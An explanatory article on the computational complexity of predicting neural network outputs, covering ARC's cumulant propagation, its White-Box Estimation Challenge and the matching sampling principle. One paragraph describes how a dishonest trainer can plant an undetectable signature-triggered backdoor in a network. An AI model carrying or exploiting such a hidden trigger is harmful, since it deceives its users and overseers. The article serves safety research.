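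Shortcuts can still disappear as neurons are added. With 30 variables and 10 clauses, a forecaster can pick one literal to make true in each clause and look for picks that don't contradict each other. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to pick, far fewer than the roughly one billion possible inputs. With 19 clauses there are 1.16 billion ways, and the method is worse than exhaustive search. But even an NP-hard problem can have a method that is far faster than trying every input. As of August 2026, the fastest known algorithm for 3-SAT took about 1.307ⁿ steps for n variables, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. For 30 variables that is about 3,000 steps, ignoring polynomial factors, and the speedup does not depend on having few clauses.

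When inputs are real numbers, size matters more directly. The neurons of a one-layer ReLU network divide the input space into regions, and the output is linear within each region. N neurons and d inputs give at most about N^d regions. A program can check them one by one in time polynomial in N for any fixed d. But with the five inputs of the collision-avoidance networks, doubling the neurons in such a layer would multiply the number of regions by up to 32 while only doubling the computation needed to run the network. By the growth test, larger networks are therefore harder to predict with this method. Whether a better method exists depends on results that the events of October 2026 have changed.

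### Averages and rare outputs

In the worked example, five of the eight inputs give 1, so the network's average output is 5/8. For any 3-SAT network, the exact average is the number of solutions divided by the number of inputs. Counting problems like this belong to the class #P. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, and probably much harder.

Sampling avoids this difficulty because it gives only an approximate answer, and no worst-case theorem rules it out, however large or contrived the network is. Most complexity theorists also expect that a deterministic polynomial-time method could match sampling's accuracy on every network, but nobody has proved this.

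A rough estimate of an ordinary average is easy, but even a rough estimate of the probability of a very rare output is NP-hard in the worst case. If a formula with 100 variables has a billion solutions, they make up less than one part in 10²¹ of the possible inputs, so sampling will almost certainly find none, just as it would if there were no solutions. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would have to tell these cases apart.

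In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that no circuit of polynomial size can solve a counting problem called the permanent using only additions and multiplications. To compute the permanent of an n × n table, you multiply together n entries, one from each row and column, and add up the products for every way of choosing them. But Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that circuits working on individual bits may be much more powerful, so this result does not rule out a fast counting method on an ordinary computer.

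### Finding an explanation

A forecaster might hope to find the reason for a network's output and use it to predict other outputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies three precise definitions of such a reason. The example network, which outputs 1 on the input 1, 1, 1, can illustrate all three.

One is the smallest change to the input that alters the output. In the example, changing b to 0 is enough. Another is the smallest part of the input that determines the output whatever the rest is. Here b = 1 and c = 1 together determine it, and no single value does. The last is the number of ways to fill in the rest of the input, once part of it is fixed, that give the same output. If only a = 1 is fixed, two of the four ways give 1.

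Barceló and colleagues showed that it takes polynomial time to find the smallest change to an input that alters a single neuron's output, or the smallest part of the input that determines that output. Both problems are NP-hard for networks with several layers. Counting exactly how many inputs produce a given output is #P-hard even for a single neuron, if its weights are large enough. Barceló and colleagues also proved a result suggesting that deeper networks are harder to explain than shallow ones, even when the explanations are short.

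One way to explain a network's behaviour is to find a circuit, a small part of the network that produces the behaviour on its own. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) showed that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard in many versions of the problem, and that in many cases even finding an approximately smallest one is intractable.

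The hardness theorem concerns finding the smallest circuit, and less ambitious searches are much easier. Suppose you want a circuit that gives the right output for one input and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without. You can put the neurons in order, remove the first half, check the output, and keep narrowing down the point at which removing one more neuron makes the output wrong. For a 300-neuron network this takes about nine passes. The circuit may be much larger than necessary, but prediction only needs one small enough to save work.

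### The refuted hypothesis

An NP-hard problem probably has no polynomial-time algorithm, but NP-hardness alone doesn't establish how much time the problem needs. For sharper estimates, complexity theorists have relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Under a stronger version, called SETH, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case than trying all 2ⁿ inputs when the clauses are long enough.

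Both hypotheses are false. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation in October 2026. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2 to the power n log log n/√log n, ignoring constant factors in the exponent. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which contradicts ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms also count the solutions, so they give exact averages for 3-SAT networks in less than exponential time.

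NP-hardness results still hold, because their proofs never used ETH. Whether P equals NP is still open. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% because of the refutation, then raised it by a point after the result on the permanent.

The refutation of ETH removes the support for the sharper estimates. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) used ETH to argue that checking regions one by one is close to the best possible way to verify a small-depth ReLU network. Without ETH, nobody has shown that the exponent of N in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. The same paper proves that the exponent must grow at least somewhat, under an assumption that the refutation leaves open. The assumption is that no method for finding k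 points in a graph that are all linked to one another can keep the exponent of the graph's size fixed as k increases.

The refutation of SETH also affects what is known about how much computation a single forward pass needs on a long prompt. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) gives an algorithm for the attention stage whose work grows almost in proportion to the number of tokens, as long as the numbers it compares stay below a certain size. For larger numbers, the paper uses SETH to prove that the work must grow nearly with the square of the number of tokens. The algorithm still works, but the proof no longer establishes that limit.

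Losing a lower bound does not by itself provide a faster algorithm. Fortnow notes that the false hypotheses may still have true consequences, and that the new method brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. GPT-2 XL presents the same obstacle. Searching all of its longest prompts takes about 2^16,000 passes, but a 3-SAT formula for a single pass needs variables for the intermediate results of about 3 trillion operations. To beat exhaustive search, the new method would have to reduce an exponent in the trillions to below 16,000.

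Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with OpenAI's own parameter choices, OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. A formula that large would not fit in any computer's memory.

### Worst networks and typical ones

The number of linear regions shows how far typical networks can be from the worst case. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) proved that this number can grow exponentially with depth. The construction repeatedly folds the input range onto itself. On inputs from 0 to 1, two neurons can compute 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each further layer that applies the same function doubles the number of peaks. With 48 layers of two neurons each, the graph has 2⁴⁸ straight pieces (about 281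 trillion), each a linear region. A single layer with the same 96 neurons can produce at most 97 pieces.

A network with many regions can still be easy to predict. To get the output of this 48-layer network, you can multiply x by 2⁴⁸, take the remainder after division by 2, and subtract that remainder from 2 if it is above 1. This takes a few operations instead of a pass through 96 neurons, and the difference grows with depth.

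Networks also rarely come close to the maximum number of regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proved that for networks with random weights, the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, whatever the depth. For 96 neurons, that is on the order of a hundred regions rather than 281 trillion. In the paper's experiments, training did not bring the number close to the maximum. The total number of regions can still be enormous when inputs consist of hundreds of numbers, as images do, so checking every region remains infeasible for them.

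For some algorithms, the slow inputs depend on such exact values that a little random noise makes them easy, which helps explain why those algorithms work well in practice. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) rules out this explanation for exact checks of ReLU networks, where hard cases can remain hard after noise is added.

People can also put hard cases into useful networks on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can make a network misbehave only when the input carries a valid digital signature. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who can query the network but lacks the secret key has no practical way to find such an input. Under a further cryptographic assumption, the paper also constructs backdoors for certain simple networks that stay hidden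 even from someone who has all the weights. The difficulty of triggering the signature backdoor depends on the key's length, so it is the same in small and large networks.

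## Predicting random networks from their weights

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, have studied networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. These networks are easier to predict than the worst case. The researchers proved that a calculation on the weights can give such a network's average output with much less computation than sampling. The reduction depends on the network's width and depth.

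### One neuron

Suppose that the weighted sum inside a ReLU neuron follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The neuron outputs 0 for half of its inputs and the sum itself for the other half. Its average output is

∫₀^∞ x e^(−x²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dx = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.399σ.

A forecaster can calculate the neuron's average output without running it. If the forecaster samples instead, single outputs vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.584σ, so the estimate from 10,000 samples is typically off by 0.0058σ, or 1.5% of the true average.

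If the inputs are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1, σ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so a neuron with weights 3 and 4 has σ = 5 and an average output of 1.99. Computing σ for a whole layer takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, the same as one forward pass, so the exact averages for a single-layer network take about as much computation as one sample.

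Calculation has an even greater advantage over sampling for rare events. A standard formula gives the probability that a Gaussian sum lands more than five standard deviations above its mean as about 2.9 in ten million. A forecaster who samples needs about 3.5 million runs on average to see this happen once.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

The second layer is harder to predict because its inputs are the outputs of ReLU neurons. These outputs are never negative, so their distributions are far from Gaussian, and the outputs of neurons that share inputs tend to rise and fall together. But a sum of many weakly related terms is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of each term, so a forecaster can treat the sum as Gaussian and then correct for the difference.

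A three-neuron network shows how well this works. Two neurons apply ReLU to independent Gaussian inputs with standard deviation 1, and the third applies ReLU to the difference between their outputs. The exact average of the final output is 1/(2√π), or 0.282. The difference has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.826, so treating it as Gaussian gives an estimate of 0.826/√(2π) = 0.329, which is 17% too high. Correcting for the distribution's heavier-than-Gaussian tails lowers the estimate to 0.313.

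If the first layer has 256 such neurons, half added and half subtracted, the Gaussian estimate is only about 0.04% too high. Sampling would need about 14 million runs to be as accurate.

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape and position of a distribution. The first cumulant of a variable X, written κ(X), is its mean. The second is its variance or, for two variables, their covariance κ(X, Y), which equals the average of XY minus κ(X)κ(Y). The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are. Both also have versions for groups of variables. All cumulants from the third onwards are zero for a Gaussian, so the first few describe a nearly Gaussian distribution well.

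ARC introduced a method called cumulant propagation in 2022. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues developed it for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). In an MLP, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, and there is no attention stage.

1. Choose K, the highest order of cumulant to keep.
2. Write down the cumulants of the input. For independent standard Gaussians, each variance is 1 and everything else is 0.
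3. At each multiplication by weights, combine the cumulants with the same weights. This step is exact. The variance of aX + bY, for example, is a²κ(X, X) + 2abκ(X, Y) + b²κ(Y, Y).
4. At each ReLU, replace the function with a polynomial that fits it best where inputs are most common, calculate the new cumulants from that, and drop those above order K.
5. After the last layer, read off the first cumulants, which are the estimated averages.

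The method runs no inputs through the network. ARC calls such estimates mechanistic because they follow from the weights and do not assume that unseen inputs resemble sampled ones.

The covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n in a network of width n, so its higher powers soon become negligible. A neuron's covariance with itself does not shrink with width, so Wu and colleagues handle cumulants with repeated neurons separately in step 4. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling as the network got wider, and the method did worse than sampling.

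### What the method saves

The number of cumulants grows quickly with their order. A network of width 256 has 65,536 covariances per layer, 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. Wu and colleagues found a compressed way to store the highest-order cumulants, which reduces computation by a factor of n when that order is three or higher. The comparison below between their method and sampling leaves out constant factors and the effect of depth.

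| Highest order kept | Computation, in forward passes | Samples needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a fixed number | n |
| 2 | n | n² |
| 3 | n | n³ |
| 4 | n² | n⁴ |

The main theorem compares the time each method needs to reach a mean squared error of ε² at a fixed depth. Sampling needs 1/ε² passes of about n² operations each, so it takes time of order n²/ε². The best algorithm takes time of order n/ε², which is n times less. This holds only if ε² is at most of order 1/n² and ε shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. At width 256, the first condition roughly means that sampling would need at least 65,536 passes. For less accurate estimates, the paper proves only that the basic version of the algorithm matches sampling, up to a constant factor. The proofs also assume polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, but the experiments with ReLU agreed with the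 theory.

By the saving test, then, a wider random network is relatively easier to predict than a narrower one of the same depth. It takes more compute to run, but the shortcut's saving grows in proportion to the width.

Constant factors matter at realistic sizes, so Wu and colleagues measured the method's efficiency directly. They tested networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, and found the true averages from 17 billion samples. At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With 4 hidden layers, they were usually 10 to 100 times as efficient, and in some cases the method reached the same accuracy with under a hundredth of the operations. With 8 hidden layers, the version that kept fourth-order cumulants was less efficient than sampling. Spreading the sample inputs more evenly, a standard improvement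 called quasi-Monte Carlo, made sampling up to about 10 times as efficient, but still less efficient than the best versions of the method in the shallower networks.

These comparisons count operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that cumulant propagation was often slower than sampling on actual hardware, though nobody had seriously tried to optimise the code.

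The results for rare outputs are more impressive. The researchers took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the output was 1 if the sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding the threshold. Third-order propagation took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For any event rarer than about 1 in 5,695, an estimate from that many samples is worse than guessing zero. Propagation had a typical error of under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, or roughly two in a million. By the usual formula for sampling error, matching this would take about 6 million samples, over 1,000 times the computation. Propagation still beat every alternative the researchers tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

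Someone who only watches a network's outputs needs about 1/p passes for an event of probability p. For at least one class of networks, predicting from the weights avoids needing that many passes.

### Depth works against width

Every layer adds a small error, and later layers carry it forward. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, measured relative to the variance of the output, is at most

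c_K (L/n)^K,

where L is the number of hidden layers, n the width and c_K a constant that depends only on K. With K = 3, doubling the width cuts this bound by a factor of eight and doubling the depth raises it by the same factor. If both double, the accuracy stays the same.

The saving in computation depends on the network's width n and depth L. With K = 2, propagation takes about as much computation as n passes and is as accurate as about (n/L)² samples, so the saving scales as n/L², and doubling both width and depth halves it. With K = 3, the compressed storage makes the computation grow with the square of the depth. The saving then scales as n²/L⁴, so doubling both cuts it to a quarter. In both cases, the saving stays constant only if the width grows as the square of the depth.

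Language models have grown more in width than in depth. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of width 1,600, so L/n = 0.03. GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, so L/n = 0.0078, almost four times smaller. If they were random MLPs of those shapes, the error bound for K = 3 would be 57 times lower for the GPT-3 shape, and n/L² would rise from 0.69 to 1.33, so the larger network would have the larger saving.

The result does not apply to GPT models, which are not random MLPs. Cumulant propagation starts from a Gaussian approximation and keeps the lowest-order corrections, which are the largest when the weights are random. Training can make a few high-order corrections matter far more, and the method would drop them. GPT models also have attention stages, which multiply activations by one another, and their inputs are text, for which nobody has a formula. Wu and colleagues list such inputs among the open challenges.

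In a small experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained an MLP of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using propagation instead of samples to estimate the error at each step. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the method's guarantees no longer hold once training makes the weights non-random.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

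The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that its methods "break down as the depth grows". To find better ones, ARC set up a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants wrote programs that take the weights of a random ReLU MLP and estimate the average output of every neuron in the last layer. Any method was allowed, including sampling. The score was the mean squared error multiplied by the share of a fixed computing budget that the program used, with a minimum share so that inaccurate programs could not win by using very little computation.

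After a warm-up with 8-layer networks, the first round in the summer of 2026 used networks of width 256 and depth 32. The compute budget allowed about 65,000 forward passes. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, was 1/8, which made these networks a hard test for cumulant propagation. The published methods that used only formulas did worse than methods built on sampling.

The public scores below come from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an entrant's collection of results from the public write-ups. Lower scores are better.

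| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Team Puffi's formula-only estimator | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Team Puffi's sampling hybrid | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Top remaining entry, method unpublished | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

Like the other successful published methods, the hybrid got most of its accuracy from sampling. In a ReLU network without added constants, doubling the input doubles the output, so only the input's direction needs sampling. Team Puffi ran the network on 66,048 directions spread very evenly over the sphere, in opposite pairs, and skipped neurons that almost never fired. It then used a formula to estimate the averages at layer 9, compared them with the sampled averages, and used the difference to correct the final answer. This correction removed 17.6% of the error.

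There may be little left to gain from choosing the sample inputs better. Another entrant proved that, for a theoretical model of very wide networks of depth 32, no fixed set of that many directions with positive weights can beat the best known set by more than about 0.023%. After AIcrowd removed two entries with better scores, the top remaining entry had a raw error about a fifth of the published hybrids'. It probably used a different method, but its author had not explained it by August.

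Formulas did badly at depth 32 because error accumulated. Team Puffi found that the error of ARC's method grew as depth to the power 2.69 for K = 3 and 4.13 for K = 4, close to the powers of 3 and 4 in the conjectured bound. According to the first version of the census, the benefit of third-order propagation fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where it was also unstable, and fourth-order propagation ran out of memory on a machine with 122 GB.

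In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026) trained an estimator on about half a million random networks to learn the corrections instead of deriving them. The estimator used no samples at prediction time, but its score of 1.95 × 10⁻⁶ was three times worse than that of plain sampling.

Another experiment in the census suggests that the difficulty is in calculating cumulants accurately without running the network. An entrant gave a formula-based estimator the true mean and covariance at every layer, which no real program would have. Its score improved to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, ahead of Team Puffi's hybrid. When the entrant added each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants, the score reached 8.2 × 10⁻⁹, better than every entry left on the board. Low-order cumulants at each layer therefore contain enough information to beat sampling at this depth.

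### Where sampling overtakes formulas

The contest's first round left open whether the problem was too much depth or too little width. jamesrahenry compared a basic formula method with plain sampling at five widths and seven depths, using equal computation, and found that both width and depth mattered. The sampler could run twice as many inputs as the network was wide, which takes about as much computation as second-order propagation. The table gives the depth at which sampling overtook the formula. If the saving grows as n/L², that depth should grow as the square root of the width. The last column applies this rule, starting from the result at width 256.

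| Width | Measured crossover depth | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | below 24 | 16 |
| 128 | about 24 | 23 |
| 256 | about 32 | 32 |
| 512 | 32 to 48 | 45 |
| 1,024 | 48 or more | 64 |

The measurements are coarse, but they fit the rule. They also put the first round's networks, which had width 256 and depth 32, almost exactly at the crossover. The ratio of the two methods' errors for those networks was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.38). By the same rule, a random MLP as wide as GPT-2 XL would reach the crossover at about 80 layers and one as wide as GPT-3 at about 220, more than the 48 and 96 layers those models have.

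The second round tested the same point on networks of width 1,024 and depth 16, with a budget of 65,536 forward passes. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that variations of sampling tended to do best in the first round and that the organisers wanted to make cumulant propagation more competitive. The new shape lowered L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, which reduces the conjectured error bound for K = 3 by a factor of 512.

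The ranking of methods reversed. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an estimator that used third-order propagation with an approximate fourth-order correction. The estimator stood about tenth on the public leaderboard in September. It scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, while pure sampling scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, over 200 times worse. The top entries did better than 504aldo's estimator.

At this size, ARC's published third-order algorithm needs 3.7 times the allowed computation, because each layer creates new third-order cumulants and the program has to carry all of them through every later layer. 504aldo found that a layer's cumulants fit into 384 dimensions instead of 1,024 four layers later, and into 224 seven layers later, with little loss of accuracy. Together with faster matrix multiplication and some algebra, this reduced the computation to a quarter of the allowed amount.

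Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The September scores come from a public set of networks. AIcrowd will award the prizes based on a rerun with networks that no entrant has seen, and will announce the winners on 15 November. The rerun could change the order of the leading entries, but it is unlikely to eliminate a 200-fold gap between two families of methods.

### The matching sampling principle

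ARC hopes to extend these results from random networks to all networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states the goal as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network architecture has an estimator with the following property. For any setting of the weights, there is a piece of advice, at most a constant factor longer than the weights themselves, that describes the structure of the network. Given the weights, the advice and a tolerance ε, the estimator

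- takes no more time than about 1/ε² forward passes, up to a constant factor;
- has a mean squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what sampling achieves with 1/ε² passes;
- is mechanistic.

This has a loophole, because the advice could contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the network's input into two parts. One part, the context, is chosen at random after the advice is fixed, and the estimator has to find the average over the other part. Its error has to be as low as sampling's only on average across contexts. Advice of limited length can't list the answers for a vast number of contexts, so it has to describe something more general about the network.

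The advice must also be possible to find, so a second version of the principle is that a program with access to the training process can produce the advice in at most a constant factor more time than training took. The program would build its description step by step as training builds structure in the weights. Predicting random networks requires no advice, which is why ARC began with them.

The third condition has no formal definition. ARC describes a mechanistic estimator as one that deduces the average from the network's structure. In ARC's example, an estimator has no useful advice, a rough calculation suggests an average of 0, and the network outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs that the estimator checks. Someone who samples would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator doesn't extrapolate from those hundred inputs. It keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest of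 the 2ⁿ possible inputs and answers 100/2ⁿ. As a rule of thumb, a mechanistic estimator avoids random and pseudorandom samples. Researchers can work with this rule, but nobody can prove or refute the principle in general until someone defines "mechanistic" exactly.

The reason to believe it is that a surprising average should have a cause. For example, a circuit that takes 100 bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple calculation estimates 50%. About 10,000 samples are enough to notice the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must produce it. Perhaps several parts reuse the same input bits, in which case the advice can describe the reuse and the estimator can adjust its calculation. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then the advice can identify the ten bits,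 and the estimator can check every combination, which takes fewer passes than sampling.

The last case also shows why ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling. Some facts about a network may have no explanation shorter than a list of cases. If there is only time to check 512 combinations, the estimator has to guess the rest, and its error is not much lower than sampling's.

### What the principle would mean for larger networks

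If the principle is true, averages over a larger network take more computation to predict but are no harder to predict. For a given accuracy, a mechanistic estimate needs computation equivalent to the same number of passes whatever the network's size, provided the constant factors do not grow with size. An estimate to within one percentage point would take the equivalent of a few thousand passes for GPT-2 XL, GPT-4 or a network a million times larger. The computation needed for preparation would grow only as fast as that needed for training.

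Sampling needs no more passes on a larger network than on a small one. If the principle holds, methods that work from the weights can keep up with sampling as networks grow. That would contradict the view that such methods exist for small networks but must fail on large ones. It would not guarantee a constant advantage over sampling, because an estimator that is 100 times as efficient as sampling on a small network and only equal to it on a large one still satisfies the principle. The answer to the growth test would therefore be no, but the saving test would remain open.

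The preparation could take a lot of computation. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, some 360,000 times the 8.8 × 10¹⁷ that sampling needs to estimate one average over 1,000-token prompts to within a percentage point. Preparing advice with that much computation makes sense only for someone with a great many questions, or with a question about an output so rare that sampling is hopeless.

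Under the principle, an estimator is only expected to be as accurate as sampling, but ARC hopes to do better on rare outputs, which it cares about most. Suppose that a disaster happens only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the advice shows that the conditions are independent, the probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas seeing the disaster directly would take around 10¹⁸. ARC expects trained networks to have a lot of structure that an estimator could use in this way, though it would usually be too complicated for a person to follow. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the plan, which is to detect structure as training adds it, turn it into advice, estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the model to lower that estimate.

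Wu and colleagues point out that this bold conjecture would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning from the rules and from the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies, without having them play. The evidence so far comes mostly from random objects, such as wide random MLPs and random logical formulas. For trained networks, ARC reported only partial progress in 2025, on networks with one very wide hidden layer where training changes only the output weights. Even for random networks, nobody knows how to match sampling when the depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required error shrinks towards zero.

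Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, are even harder to predict. Reusing weights lets complicated structure arise by chance, as it can in a cellular automaton, and ARC thinks that solving the random version could be a large step towards the full principle. A language model also reuses its weights for every token it writes, so a method for single passes through random MLPs would not be enough to predict a long answer, even if the model's weights were random.

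Mechanistic estimators cannot always beat sampling by the small margin that ARC had conjectured. Sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/N after N samples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has squared errors with a finite sum, which amounts to a speedup by a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) presents estimators that achieve this for several problems, including estimating the fraction of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula. It also reports a counterexample to the general conjecture, which an internal OpenAI model found and proved. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which requires only that a mechanistic estimator match sampling.

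## Small trained networks analysed completely

The formulas for random networks don't account for any structure that training creates. To study that structure, ARC trained networks small enough for a person to inspect every weight. The collection, *AlgZoo*, contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that take a list of numbers, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, and output the position of the second-largest.

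These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time:

new state = ReLU(W × old state + w × next number).

The state is a list with one value per neuron. After the last number, a final set of weights turns the state into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. A network with d neurons and n input numbers has d + d² + dn parameters. For three of these networks, the researchers tried to deduce the accuracy from the weights alone.

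| Neurons | Numbers read | Parameters | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

### Ten parameters

The smallest network reads x₀ and then x₁, and should pick the smaller one. Rescaling its neurons, which doesn't affect the answers, makes the two input weights exactly +1 and −1. After the first step, one neuron therefore holds ReLU(x₀) and the other holds ReLU(−x₀), so only one of them is active. Suppose that x₀ is positive. After the second step the neurons hold

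ReLU(x₁ − ax₀) and ReLU(cx₀ − x₁),

where a and c are weights, with a at most 1 and c at least 1. Let D be the score for x₁ minus the score for x₀. D equals −P times the first neuron plus Q times the second, and the weights make P and Q positive. There are three cases.

- If x₁ is above cx₀, only the first neuron is active. D is negative, and the network correctly picks x₀.
- If x₁ is below ax₀, only the second neuron is active. D is positive, and the network correctly picks x₁.
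- In between, both are active, and D = (aP + cQ)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁.

In the last case the network is always right only if the two coefficients are equal. In the trained network they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. D therefore changes sign along a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048, and the network makes mistakes only between that line and the line x₁ = x₀. The angle between the lines is half of 1/2,048 of a radian. Negative values of x₀ give a second wedge of about the same size. Pairs of independent Gaussians are equally likely to point in any direction, so the error rate is

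1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000,

which is very close to the measured rate.

This calculation takes a few operations. Sampling takes 13,000 passes on average to find one mistake, and about 1.3 million to measure the error rate to within a tenth of its value. The analysis also shows that setting every weight to +1 or −1, with the right signs, makes the two coefficients equal and the accuracy exactly 100%.

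### More steps, more cases

The argument above has six cases, three for each sign of x₀. A larger network has many more, because each neuron can be on or off at each step. The smallest network has at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations, the 32-parameter network 4,096, and the 432-parameter network 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸. Most combinations never occur, but the number that do can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the smallest network, the second step turned two cases into six. If every later step also tripled the number, there would be 39,366 cases after ten steps.

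Sampling doesn't have this problem, and a method that works from the weights has to match its efficiency. Estimating the 432-parameter network's accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 450 passes, or 2.6 million operations, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

The researchers reduced the number of cases for the 32-parameter network by using approximate symmetries, so that one calculation could stand for several similar ones. They produced two estimates with different symmetries and amounts of computation. To check that a good result was not luck, they added enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy, then measured the estimates' average error over many noisy copies. The method roughly matched sampling. It also helped them build a network of this kind by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

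The 432-parameter network has too many cases to check, so the researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable role. Two of the 16 neurons together track the largest number so far. One holds the previous maximum, and the other holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. As the network reads 0.3, 1.2 and 0.5, the first neuron holds roughly 0, 0.3 and 1.2, and the second holds 0.3, 0.9 and 0. Their sums, 0.3, 1.2 and 1.2, are the running maximum. Three more neurons build on this pair. Two of them compare the newest number with the maximum of a list that leaves out one recent number. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, so these values help to locate the largest number.

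ARC used the same idea to design a network with 22 neurons that is 99% accurate. But the trained network has only 16 neurons. ARC described the first five, but had no good way to handle the small errors in those descriptions, and most of the other 11 have strong connections to many other neurons. ARC explained part of the mechanism but could not turn the explanation into a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy, and it set this problem as a public challenge.

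Two readers of the post have taken the analysis further. One found a formula for four neurons that depends on the two largest numbers so far and on how long ago the maximum arrived. It accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the values it describes. The other found that replacing all but the two largest numbers with zero raises the accuracy to 100%. This reader also found that after a large number, the same neurons tend to stay on or off, and when they do, the remaining steps merge into a single linear calculation. Neither reader had produced an accuracy estimate that matched sampling. Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a trained network's structure into advice for an estimator.

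### Surprise accounting

An accurate estimate could still be a poor explanation if it is only a long list of checks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a way to measure this in bits. A fact that had one chance in 2ᵏ of being true by luck costs k bits, and

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

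The first term counts the things in the explanation that "work out" for no stated reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given the explanation.

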